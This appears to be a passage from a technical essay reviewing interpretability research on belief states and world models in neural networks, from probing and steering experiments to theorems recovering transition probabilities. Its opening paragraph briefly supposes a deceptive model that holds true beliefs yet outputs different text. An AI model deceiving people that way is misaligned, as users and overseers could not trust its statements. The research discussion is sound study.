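Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the output changes as it should. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is harder for beliefs than for grammatical number, because what an agent does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they produce different text. The counting agent raises the same problem, since the same answers could come from a player who wants to be right or one who wants to be wrong.

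Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that internal representations are necessary for belief in general. They defend their criteria partly by arguing that a representation meeting them would be useful to people studying the model. They include uniformity largely for this reason, and they allow that better decoding methods could make a scattered representation count as uniform. Realists may object that whether a model has a belief should not depend on the quality of anyone's tools. The approach is still a reasonable guide to research, because nobody can test for a belief in a format that no available decoder can read.

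They also discuss the philosopher Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to misrepresent. They find it redundant for their purposes, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. The criterion is more useful for the five-signal agents. If the signals are really correct with probability 0.6, the Bayesian agent's 0.927 is wrong and the correct figure is 0.771. The recording agent can't make this error, because its record of the signals is correct and any mistake about the probability is in the observer's decoder.

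Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set no criterion for how beliefs should change over time, because philosophers agree less about such rules and the techniques for measuring changes are still immature. They suggest that it may be reasonable to require some consistency within a single conversation. The omission matters for the belief-state theorem because Bayes' rule defines the belief the theorem is about. A network could meet all four of their criteria on settled facts, such as which country Paris is in, and still handle a stream of noisy signals with a counter that stops at three instead of applying Bayes' rule.

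## What has been found inside trained networks

In a small enough problem, an experimenter can compute the true belief after every history and check whether a network represents it. Since 2020, researchers have done this with networks trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence and with networks trained to earn reward. Most of the clear positive results come from the prediction networks, which limits what we can conclude about agents.

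### Recurrent agents that behave optimally

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied networks that face a new task in every episode and must infer the task from their observations. In one task, each episode uses a coin with an unknown bias, and the network predicts every toss. The bias is the hidden state, and an optimal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The networks were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, trained on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Episodes lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards almost matched those of the optimal agents.

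Mikulik and colleagues compared the LSTM's internal states with the optimal agent's using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if some map between their states preserves the transitions and outputs. They trained a small network to convert each LSTM memory state into the corresponding state of the optimal agent, and another to do the reverse. The first map worked well, and the optimal agent gave nearly the same outputs from the converted states as the LSTM gave from its own. A decoder can therefore recover the belief from the LSTM's memory, though the decoder is nonlinear.

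The reverse map, from the optimal agent's states to the LSTM's, often worked less well. The optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the LSTM may be in two different states, in which case no function of the optimal agent's state can recover the LSTM's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs' summaries are sufficient but not minimal, and they point out that nothing in the training rewards a smaller memory. This is direct evidence against the premise in Wentworth's theorem that storage is minimal, at least for networks of this kind.

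In a control experiment by Mikulik and colleagues, an untrained LSTM matched the optimal agent's states about as well as a trained one on many tasks. They suggest that a large recurrent network with random weights sends almost every history to its own memory state, so a flexible decoder can recover anything that depends on the history. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

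Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argued from behavior alone. In their simplest task, one of two slot machines always pays 1 and the other never pays, and the agent gets ten pulls. They compared an ordinary recurrent agent with a second agent. They wiped the second agent's memory after every pull but, from the second pull on, told it which machine pays. Both agents averaged 9.5, the expected total from guessing once and then choosing correctly nine times. In a second task, with a goal at one end of a corridor, both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

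Alver and Precup conclude that the recurrent agent's activity serves as a belief about which task it faces, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. One pull removes all uncertainty about the machines, and remembering which machine pays is the same as remembering which action to repeat. An agent that stored only "keep pulling the left one" would also earn 9.5. Alver and Precup did not decode or edit the agent's memory, so their experiment does not test any of the criteria for representing a belief.

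### The belief geometry of a sequence predictor

The best-known result concerns a transformer that only predicts. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) generated sequences with hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9, and the model then emits the current state's symbol with probability 0.85.

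A belief about Mess3 consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol without showing it the hidden states. The network's residual stream is a list of 64 numbers that every layer reads and adds to. When they fitted a linear regression from these numbers to the three probabilities, the decoded points reproduced the fractal.

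Three controls support the conclusion that the belief is linearly readable in this network. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's architecture alone does not produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the center of the triangle.

Mess3 is an easy case, however, because its next-symbol probabilities carry the same information as the belief. With the numbers above, the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × b(A), where b(A) is the probability of the state that favors A. The other two symbols follow the same formula. A network that encoded only its next-symbol probabilities would therefore also encode the belief.

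A second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues did not find these beliefs in any single layer, but they did find them with a linear decoder that read all the layers together. The distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched the distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the distances between next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that its next prediction did not need. This evidence is a little weaker than the result for Mess3, because a decoder that reads every layer has several times as many numbers to work with.

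Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without a linear representation of the belief, so the task does not require the belief to be linearly readable. They also state that they did not test whether their own network performs anything like a Bayesian update.

### How a transformer arrives at the belief

Bayes' rule works one observation at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention heads add up contributions from earlier positions, with weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 cope with this. Their hypothesis was that attention computes the best summary that it can build from separate contributions:

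constrained belief = π + Σₛ [ Pr(state now | symbol at position s) − π ]

Here π is the belief before any symbols arrive. Each symbol shifts the belief by the amount it would if it were the only symbol observed, and these shifts add together.

The same formula gives a different result from Bayes' rule on the five signals. One A-signal alone raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.7, so each A-signal adds 0.2 and each B-signal subtracts 0.2. After four A-signals and one B-signal the total is 1.1, which isn't a probability, while the true belief is 0.927. But the total is 0.5 plus 0.2 times the lead of A-signals over B-signals, so it determines the belief exactly, and a second step could convert the total into the belief.

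Piotrowski and colleagues found such a second step in their networks. After the attention heads, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal and closely matched the one the formula predicts when the emission probability was between 0.2 and 0.6. The next component, a multilayer perceptron that works on each position separately, transformed this fractal into a shape close to the true belief geometry. The formula also predicts how much weight attention should give to a symbol n positions back. For Mess3 the predicted weight is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and the measured weights followed this curve.

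A further, more surprising prediction was that when x is above 1/3, the influence of a past symbol should alternate in sign with its distance, because 1 − 3x is negative. A single attention head can't produce this alternation. Networks with one head represented the belief incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems.

This is the most detailed evidence about the updating criterion. The network computes an approximate belief afresh at every position, using a method that fits its architecture, rather than carrying a belief forward and revising it. The result resembles the output of Bayes' rule. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why training settles on this method.

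### Editing the belief

None of these experiments on predictors shows that the network uses the belief that a decoder finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the Mess3 network trained by Shai and colleagues does so. They fitted decoders to predict the true beliefs from the network's activations on every sequence of up to eight symbols. They then shifted the activations along the directions a decoder had found, so that the decoded belief moved to a chosen target, and checked whether the network's next-symbol probabilities changed to those that the target implies.

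They compared three ways of finding the directions. Ordinary least squares, the unpenalized regression used in the 2024 experiment, minimizes decoding error. Ridge regression also minimizes decoding error but penalizes large weights. Distributed alignment search directly learns the directions whose editing has the right effect on the output, regardless of decoding error.

| Method | Decoding error | Steering error | Angle to the alignment-search directions |
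|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

Emneby and colleagues used three decoders to steer the network. The one that read the belief best had almost no effect on the output. The other two steered the network about a hundred times more accurately, although their reconstructions of the triangle were visibly distorted.

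The explanation lies in how regression chooses its weights. For a direction in activation space with variance σ² and covariance c with the belief, the weight is

c / (σ² + λ/n)

where n is the number of data points and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Suppose one direction varies a lot (σ² = 1, c = 0.1) and another hardly at all (σ² = 0.00001, c = 0.0001). Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 10. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights are about 0.1 and 0.01. An unpenalized decoder therefore leans on faint directions that happen to go with the belief, whether or not the network uses them. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held over 91% of the decoder's squared weight.

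Checking the decoder on new data does not reliably reveal the problem. On held-out Mess3 sequences, the least-squares decoder was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge decoder and still had no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, when they decoded people's birth years. Editing along the least-squares direction changed the model's answers no more than leaving it alone, while editing along the ridge direction roughly halved the error. (A birth year is a fact and not a belief state, so this only shows that the problem also affects larger models.)

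So the Mess3 network does use something close to a belief, and this is the best evidence yet that a belief found in a network meets the criterion of use. The evidence is limited because Emneby and colleagues made their edits at the network's final normalization step, after which the network does little more than turn the activations into next-symbol probabilities. In Mess3, these probabilities contain the same information as the belief, so the experiment can't distinguish a network that uses a belief from one that uses a forecast of the next symbol. Making the same edits in earlier layers of a network trained on the three-bit process would be a better test. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty by its steering performance, so the ridge result is not independent evidence that decoding finds what the network uses.

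### Other processes and larger models

Transformers and LSTMs also learn processes that ordinary hidden states cannot describe compactly. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studies processes whose smallest model has a quantum state, or a state from a still wider mathematical class. The networks run on ordinary computers, and "quantum" describes only the mathematics of these states. The trained networks' activations matched the geometry of these states better than they matched beliefs from a classical approximation, and networks with random weights did not show the geometry.

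Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so a network trained only on the sequences cannot determine which hidden states produced them. The "belief" it can learn is a summary for forecasting the future, which is close to a predictive state. In many processes, this summary is a probability distribution over the states of the smallest model that generates the sequences, but it need not be.

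Shai and colleagues note that in realistic problems such as board games or natural language, a full belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in compressed form. One solution is to store separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) claims that transformers do this, and expects the pressure to do so to be extreme in the largest models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents that respond to each other. It proves that if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they remain so, and a network can therefore store them separately without loss. If one agent has three hidden states and the other has four, this takes seven numbers instead of twelve. Transformers trained to predict the joint sequence developed separate linear representations of the two beliefs.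 The paper also hypothesizes that the network's output depends on these representations, which is a stronger claim than that a decoder can read them.

The most direct evidence about large models comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). The experiment gave off-the-shelf language models, including Qwen3.5-9B, only a long sequence of symbols from a hidden Markov model, so they had to infer the process from the prompt. Linear decoders recovered the beliefs on held-out symbols much better than they recovered random or shuffled beliefs. For every process except Mess3, beliefs could also be decoded more accurately from the activations than from the true next-symbol probabilities. Mess3 is the exception one would expect from the formula above.

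A decoder fitted to one version of a process worked on similar versions but poorly on dissimilar ones. This doesn't count strongly against the models, because beliefs about different processes may have different formats. But it means a researcher could not use a decoder fitted to a known process to read a model's beliefs about an unknown one. By the criteria in the previous section, these beliefs are linearly readable but not general.

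### Why a predictor is a special case

Suppose a network reads the five signals and must give the probability that a sixth would point to A. The correct answer is 0.3 + 0.4b, where b is the probability that the state is A. This is 0.580 when A leads by one, 0.671 when it leads by three and 0.694 when it leads by five. An agent rewarded only for naming the state can treat these three cases alike, but a predictor must give a different probability in each. The usual training score for predictors depends on the probability they give to the symbol that comes next. Getting the best average score requires the exact probability, just as it would if the agent faced a threshold bet at every possible threshold.

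Two histories can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues use a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit, beginning at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two symbols are 0, 1 or 1, 0, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the third is 0, the fourth is certain to be 0 after 0, 1, 0 and certain to be 1 after 1, 0, 0. A network that had the same memory after 0, 1 as after 1, 0 would predict the third symbol correctly but could not predict the fourth correctly in both cases.

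A recurrent network can therefore reach the best possible score only if its memory keeps everything about the past that bears on any future symbol. Having to predict future symbols imposes this requirement, as a rich set of games does in Wentworth's theorem. Shai and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that the same holds for transformers, which can reread their input.

Training an agent on a single reward does not favor representing a distinction that never changes which action is best, even if that distinction would help predict the next observation. So finding beliefs in predictors is good evidence that training can produce them when the objective requires them, but it does not show that training on a reward would do the same.

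Even a predictor may have only a tiny incentive to keep different beliefs distinct. If it merges leads of three and five for A after the fifth signal, its score falls by only about 0.0004 bits per prediction in the games where one of these leads occurs. Small training errors could easily hide a loss of this size.

### Agents trained on reward

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. During training they measured the mutual information between the network's memory and the true belief, which is the number of bits one reveals about the other. In one task, the agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down. Only the agent's first observation shows which direction is correct.

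A corridor of length 50 has 102 possible situations, which take 6.67 bits to distinguish. In the best networks, the mutual information between memory and belief reached about 6.5 bits, so the memory held nearly the whole belief. Reward and mutual information rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In three other tasks and a longer version of the corridor, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60.

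These networks held far more information than the task requires. An agent that can see when it has reached the crossroads only needs to remember one bit, the direction of the treasure. Q-learning explains the difference because it trains the network to estimate the value of each action. Each step of delay reduces the value of the treasure by 2%, so going right is worth about 1.46 at the start of the corridor, while the treasure is worth 4 at the crossroads. To estimate these values correctly, the network has to keep track of where it is.

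Part of the correlation could be an artifact, because a poor policy visits fewer situations, so its memory has fewer beliefs to reflect. Lambrechts and colleagues partly address this by also measuring mutual information on histories produced by more random policies, including a fully random one. The mutual information still rose during training, but it was lower for more random policies. Because mutual information captures any kind of dependence, it shows how fully the belief could be recovered from memory, but not whether the belief is linearly readable or whether the network uses it.

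They then tested what happens to the part of the belief that the agent doesn't need for choosing actions. They added extra variables that drift at random and don't affect the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of each. During training, the agent's memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. This matches the theory of coarse summaries, in which an agent can leave the rain out of its summary if the rain never affects its choices.

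The networks kept some irrelevant information. With four extra variables, the memory still held more information about those variables than about the maze, because they are much less predictable and so there is more to know about them. Both trends continued long after the agent was playing optimally, so we cannot tell from good performance alone how much a network has discarded.

*SkyNet* (2026) reports a clearer negative result, for an agent that plays a game with hidden cards. Linear decoders read the agent's internal state at 44,179 decisions from 150 games. For the baseline agent, they estimated the hidden cards less accurately than a constant guess of the average would have. When the agent had extra outputs that shaped its internal state during training, the decoders could recover some information about both hidden-card features, but the fit was modest. A low score is hard to interpret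 because the decoders' target was the cards themselves and not the correct probabilities. Even a perfect belief would predict the cards badly if play reveals little about them. But the modified agent's better score shows that some information was available and that the baseline did not keep it in a form that linear decoders could read.

Agents can also fail to learn a state that they need. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, uses small machines that change state with each symbol. The agent sees every symbol and chooses about half of them, while the rest are random. It receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest case, the sequence must contain an even number of 1s, and the best policy succeeds 75% of the time. The agent can always work out the machine's state from the symbols, so the true belief is always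 certain, as in the corridor without random moves. Allchin therefore does not count this as belief tracking in the usual sense.

Allchin trained recurrent networks on 153 randomly generated machines with three to seven states. Networks of the same type tracked the states accurately when trained directly to name them, so they had enough memory. When the networks were trained on reward alone, a linear decoder failed to recover the state for 106 of the 153 machines. It failed for 86 of the 103 machines where no symbol leads two different states to the same next state, so that an agent can never forget the past, and for 20 of the other 50. Nonlinear decoders gave almost the same counts.

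Most of the agents without the state also played badly. Their median reward was 48% of the best possible, and only 2 of the 106 reached 85%. This is roughly what the no-aliasing theorem predicts, since an agent that merges states the task distinguishes must lose reward. The two exceptions show that an agent can do fairly well without a linearly readable state, but 85% is still well short of optimal. Allchin also checked whether the failing agents had merged only states that an optimal player could treat alike. Grouping the states that always had the same optimal value and actions changed none of the results.

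An agent can also play poorly when the decoder can read the state. On a machine that accepts only sequences ending in 1000, the decoder read the state much better than chance, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

Edits to the reward-trained agents gave mixed results. For a similar machine, which accepts sequences ending in 101, Allchin changed the activations of five separately trained agents along the decoded direction and checked whether each agent switched to the correct action for the new state. The edits worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes of the same size, and in two of the agents they worked no better than the random changes. In seven agents that had received extra training to represent the state, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with at most 21% for random changes.

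Adding a prediction task helped on one of the machines where training on reward alone had worked poorly. At each step, Allchin gave the agent an extra symbol that identified the machine's state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. The decoder then beat always guessing the most common state by 38 percentage points, compared with 14 points when the extra symbol was always noise. When the network also had to predict the symbol before seeing it, the margin rose to 47 points, about the same as when Allchin trained the network directly to name the state. Reward rose only from 90% to 93% of the optimum, so the prediction task improved the representation of the state more than it improved play.

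## Belief states and world models compared

Allchin used decoders to look for the state that a machine was in, not for the rule by which each symbol changes that state. An agent could know one without the other. A belief state concerns which state the world is in now and changes as observations arrive. A world model is knowledge of how the world changes in response to actions, usually its transition probabilities. In a stable environment, these probabilities stay the same whatever happens during an episode.

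Researchers use "world model" in different senses. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions, which would include a belief about the current state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the term for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error, and distinguish this from a representation of the current state alone. Their theorem is about transitions, so it is not evidence that agents have beliefs.

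### Needing one without the other

The five-signal problem depends on evidence about a hidden state, but it has no dynamics for the agent to learn because the state stays the same whatever the agent does. An agent that knew only that the state never changes would be right half the time.

Suppose that a robot always sees exactly where it is. Its belief is trivial because it gives probability 1 to the true position. The robot can cross a bridge in one step, which works with probability P and otherwise ends the task, or it can take a five-step detour. Arriving earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The expected score is therefore 10P − 1 for the bridge and 5 for the detour, so the robot should cross only if P is above 0.6. Knowing its position doesn't help it choose unless it also knows something about P.

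| Problem | Does the best action depend on evidence about a hidden state? | Does it depend on how the state changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Five signals | Yes | No, the state never changes |
| Robot at the bridge | No, the robot sees the state | Yes |
| Repeating tiger problem | Yes | Yes, the tiger moves after a door opens |
| Naming each signal as it arrives | No | No |

When a hidden state can change, calculating the belief requires the transition probabilities. After two A-signals, the probability of A is 0.845 if the state never changes, 0.819 if it flips with probability 0.1 between the signals, and 0.763 if it flips with probability 0.3. An agent that applies the update formula to a changing world therefore needs a world model, but an agent can have a world model without tracking a belief.

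Belief states and world models also merge when the agent doesn't know how its environment works. Zhu points out that the history can be useful even to an agent that sees the state, because past transitions help identify the dynamics. We can treat the bridge's unknown success probability P as part of the hidden state, so that the robot's belief is about a transition probability. If the robot starts out thinking every value of P equally likely and then sees 7 of 10 crossings succeed, its estimate is 8/12, or 0.67, and it should cross. After 6 successes in 10, the estimate is 7/12, or 0.58, and it should take the detour, at least if it will make the trip only once.

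### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask what an observer can infer about an environment from the choices of an agent that can achieve many goals in it. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent sees, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent's policy is a deterministic function of the history and a goal.

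The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of such subgoals to achieve in order, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A composite goal joins several sequential goals with "or". For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chances of success at each.

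The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every composite goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An optimal agent has δ = 0.

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal, in which the first action commits the agent to one of two branches:

- If the first action is a, the agent must then try action a in state s a total of N times and land in s′ at most k times.
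- If the first action is some other action b, the agent must make the same N attempts and land in s′ more than k times.

The agent can always return to s and has no deadline, so it can complete all N attempts with certainty. It can't influence how many succeed, and that number, X, follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability P. The agent's best chance of satisfying the first branch is therefore Pr(X ≤ k), and for the second it is Pr(X > k).

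As k increases, the better choice switches from the "more than k" branch to the "at most k" branch. The observer asks about every k from 0 to N and records k\*, the smallest k at which the agent commits to "at most k". For an optimal agent, k\* is the median of X, which is within 1 of the mean, NP, so k\*/N estimates P. The observer looks only at the agent's first action, and the agent never has to carry out the goal.

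This is close to Nayebi's threshold bets, because each question is roughly whether P is below k/N. Repeating the attempt lets the observer compare one probability with many thresholds, as Nayebi's lotteries do.

Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for taking the action in s and one for where the agent lands, and the first action adds another, so the depth is n = 2N + 1. With P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the depth is 101. At k = 24, the chance of "at most 24" is 0.444 and the chance of "more than 24" is 0.556, so an optimal agent chooses "more than". At k = 25, the two figures are the other way round and it chooses "at most". This gives k\* = 25 and an estimate of 0.5, which is exactly right. (The published algorithm subtracts one half from k\* and returns 0.49.)

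### The error bound

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, this is √(0.5 / 100), or about 0.07.

The proof starts from what a limited failure rate allows. An agent may commit to the worse branch only if its chance there is at least 1 − δ times its chance on the better one. At k\* − 1 the agent still chose "more than", so Pr(X ≥ k\*) must be at least 1 − δ times the chance of the opposite. This rearranges to

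Pr(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ) / (2 − δ)

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the chance that X is at least t standard deviations above its mean to 1 / (1 + t²). Combining the two gives t² ≤ 1 / (1 − δ), so k\* can't be more than 1 / √(1 − δ) standard deviations above NP. The same argument applies below NP. The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1 − P)), and dividing by N gives the bound.

For an optimal agent, the bound is one standard deviation of the success rate in N attempts. For N = 50, this is the typical error an observer would make by estimating the success rate from 50 tries of the action.

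The bound is rather loose in this example. An agent with δ = 0.5, which may succeed only half as often as the best agent, must switch between k = 23 and k = 27, so the estimate is off by at most 0.04, while the bound allows 0.1. Richens and colleagues also show that the error shrinks faster for an agent close to optimal, with one term proportional to δ/√n and another to 1/n.

The bound approaches zero as the goals get longer, for any δ below 1. With δ = 0.9, it is 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.07 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must therefore make choices that reveal accurate probabilities, provided it keeps up that success rate on long enough goals.

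At any fixed depth, this precision does not extend to rare transitions. If P is below about 0.014, the probability of no successes in 50 attempts is above one half. An optimal agent then chooses "at most 0", and the observer estimates P as 0. An agent could therefore be optimal on all these either-or goals while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

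The theorem assumes competence on all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only the either-or goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 50 attempts and 51 values of k the observer needs 102,000 questions. A binary search for the switching point reduces this to about six questions per transition, or about 12,000 in total.

### Agents that look one step ahead

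Goals of depth 1 reveal much less. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve at the very next step, its policy places no limit on any transition probability.

Suppose a light has two buttons and the agent's goal is for the light to be on at the next step. If the agent presses the left button, an observer can infer that it is at least as likely to work as the right one. But pressing the left button is optimal whether both work 1% of the time or both work 99% of the time. The proof generalizes this by showing that whatever the agent chooses for each immediate goal, those choices would be optimal in an environment where every action has the same outcome probabilities, and those probabilities can be anything.

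An observer who could rule out ties would learn which button is better, but not how good it is. A single attempt reveals more if the agent also commits to a prediction. With N = 1, which has depth 3, the agent chooses between "the transition will not happen" and "it will", and an optimal choice shows whether P is above or below one half.

### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior.

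The experiments use simpler questions than the proof. The agent chooses between making the transition happen several times in a row and having it fail several times in a row. If the transition's probability P is 0.3, two successes in a row have a probability of 0.09, three have 0.027, and ten failures have 0.028. An optimal agent therefore prefers two successes to ten failures, but ten failures to three successes. The algorithm takes the midpoint, 2.5, and solves P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10, which gives an estimate of 0.28.

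The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | Agents trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduce the error up to a depth of about 50 and very little after that. The remaining error seems to come from the agents' own estimates, which the procedure can't correct. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly, each agent tries every action in every state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average.

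Every agent failed completely (δ = 1) on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were accurate anyway, because average regret was low. The complete failures probably occurred partly because regret is relative. At P = 0.3, a run of 100 failures and a run of about 30 successes each have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. An agent that slightly misjudges P can pick a branch that is a thousand times less likely than the other, which counts as nearly total failure even though neither branch would succeed in practice.

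These agents were model-based. Each learned transition probabilities from experience and planned with them, and the algorithm received only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can recover a model that the agent has, not whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

### What it means to contain a model

In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if an observer can calculate the transition probabilities from its policy. Richens and colleagues say that they do not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Among the criteria for representing a belief, this sense of "contains" corresponds to recoverability.

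It is still a better version of recoverability than most. The observer who decodes 0.927 from a count of signals has to supply the reliability of the signals. Here the same algorithm works for every agent and every environment that meets the assumptions, and the observer supplies nothing about the transition probabilities, so that information must come from the agent.

A lookup table still qualifies, because an agent could store its first action for each of the 102,000 questions, along with some way of returning to each state, and the algorithm would recover the probabilities. For the transition with P = 0.5, the table would contain 25 entries of "more than" followed by 26 entries of "at most". The objection that no entry is a probability is weaker here than it was for the table that plays the five-signal game, because the 51 entries together encode the number 25, though clumsily.

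The result also differs from the representation theorems of decision theory. Richens and colleagues note that one can fit probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, and that such a fit reveals nothing about the real environment. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. If one assumes instead that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

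The algorithm may also fail to recover an agent's knowledge if the agent has an accurate model but plans so badly that it violates the assumption about its failure rate. Richens and colleagues accept that a decoder trained on the agent's internal activity might succeed in such a case.

### Average regret and randomized choices

Nayebi replaces the limit on the failure rate for every goal with a limit on average regret over the either-or goals, and allows the agent to randomize. The estimate adds up, over all k, the agent's probability of choosing "more than k", subtracts one half and divides by N. The average error over all transitions is at most

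t / √N + (average regret) / c(γ) + a term of order 1/N

where t = √((1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)), and γ and c(γ) are the minimum margin and the factor from Nayebi's limit on wrong bets. That limit gives the second term. It doesn't apply near the median, where the margins are too small, and the number of such values of k grows like √N, which accounts for the first term.

With γ = 0.25, 50 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, the first two terms are 0.245 and 0.015. This bound is too weak to be much use, and Nayebi says that the method is loose when N is small. With 5,000 attempts, the terms are 0.024 and 0.015. Unlike the bound for a worst-case failure rate, it doesn't go to zero as the goals get longer. An average regret of 0.05 leaves a possible error of at least 0.05, because the agent may be entirely wrong about a few transitions and right about the rest.

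Cifuentes keeps the worst-case failure rate but also allows randomization. The observer now looks for the largest k at which the agent chooses "more than k" at least as often as "at most k". The failure rate has to be below one half, since an agent that picks its branch by tossing a coin always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent and reveals nothing. The bound is

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

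For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the bound for a randomizing agent is 0.11 if δ is 0 and 0.18 if δ is 0.4, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for a deterministic agent. So randomizing makes it harder to recover information about the environment from an agent's behavior, but the agent still needs that information to do well on long goals.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. An either-or goal with 50 attempts, written out in full, is a list of about 10¹⁵ sequences, one for each pattern of successes and failures. The simpler goals, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures, have only two sequences each. For an agent with a failure rate below one half, they give an error that shrinks like (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

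### Agents that cannot see the state

None of this involves a belief in any interesting sense, because the agent sees the state. Richens and colleagues say that they do not know what an agent in a partially observed environment would have to learn about hidden variables.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to such environments, with the same bound as for randomized agents. The result covers even an agent for which every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the real states, not to what the agent observes, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Only its first action has to be informed, since it can act at random after that.

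Such an agent has a recoverable world model and tracks no belief, the reverse of the agent that counts signals in the five-signal game.

The theorem assumes a competent agent, so it also leaves open how a blind agent could come to make the right first choices. The agent can't have learned the probabilities by watching the environment. A designer who knew the probabilities would have to build them in, or someone who could see the states would have to tell the agent after each attempt whether it had succeeded.

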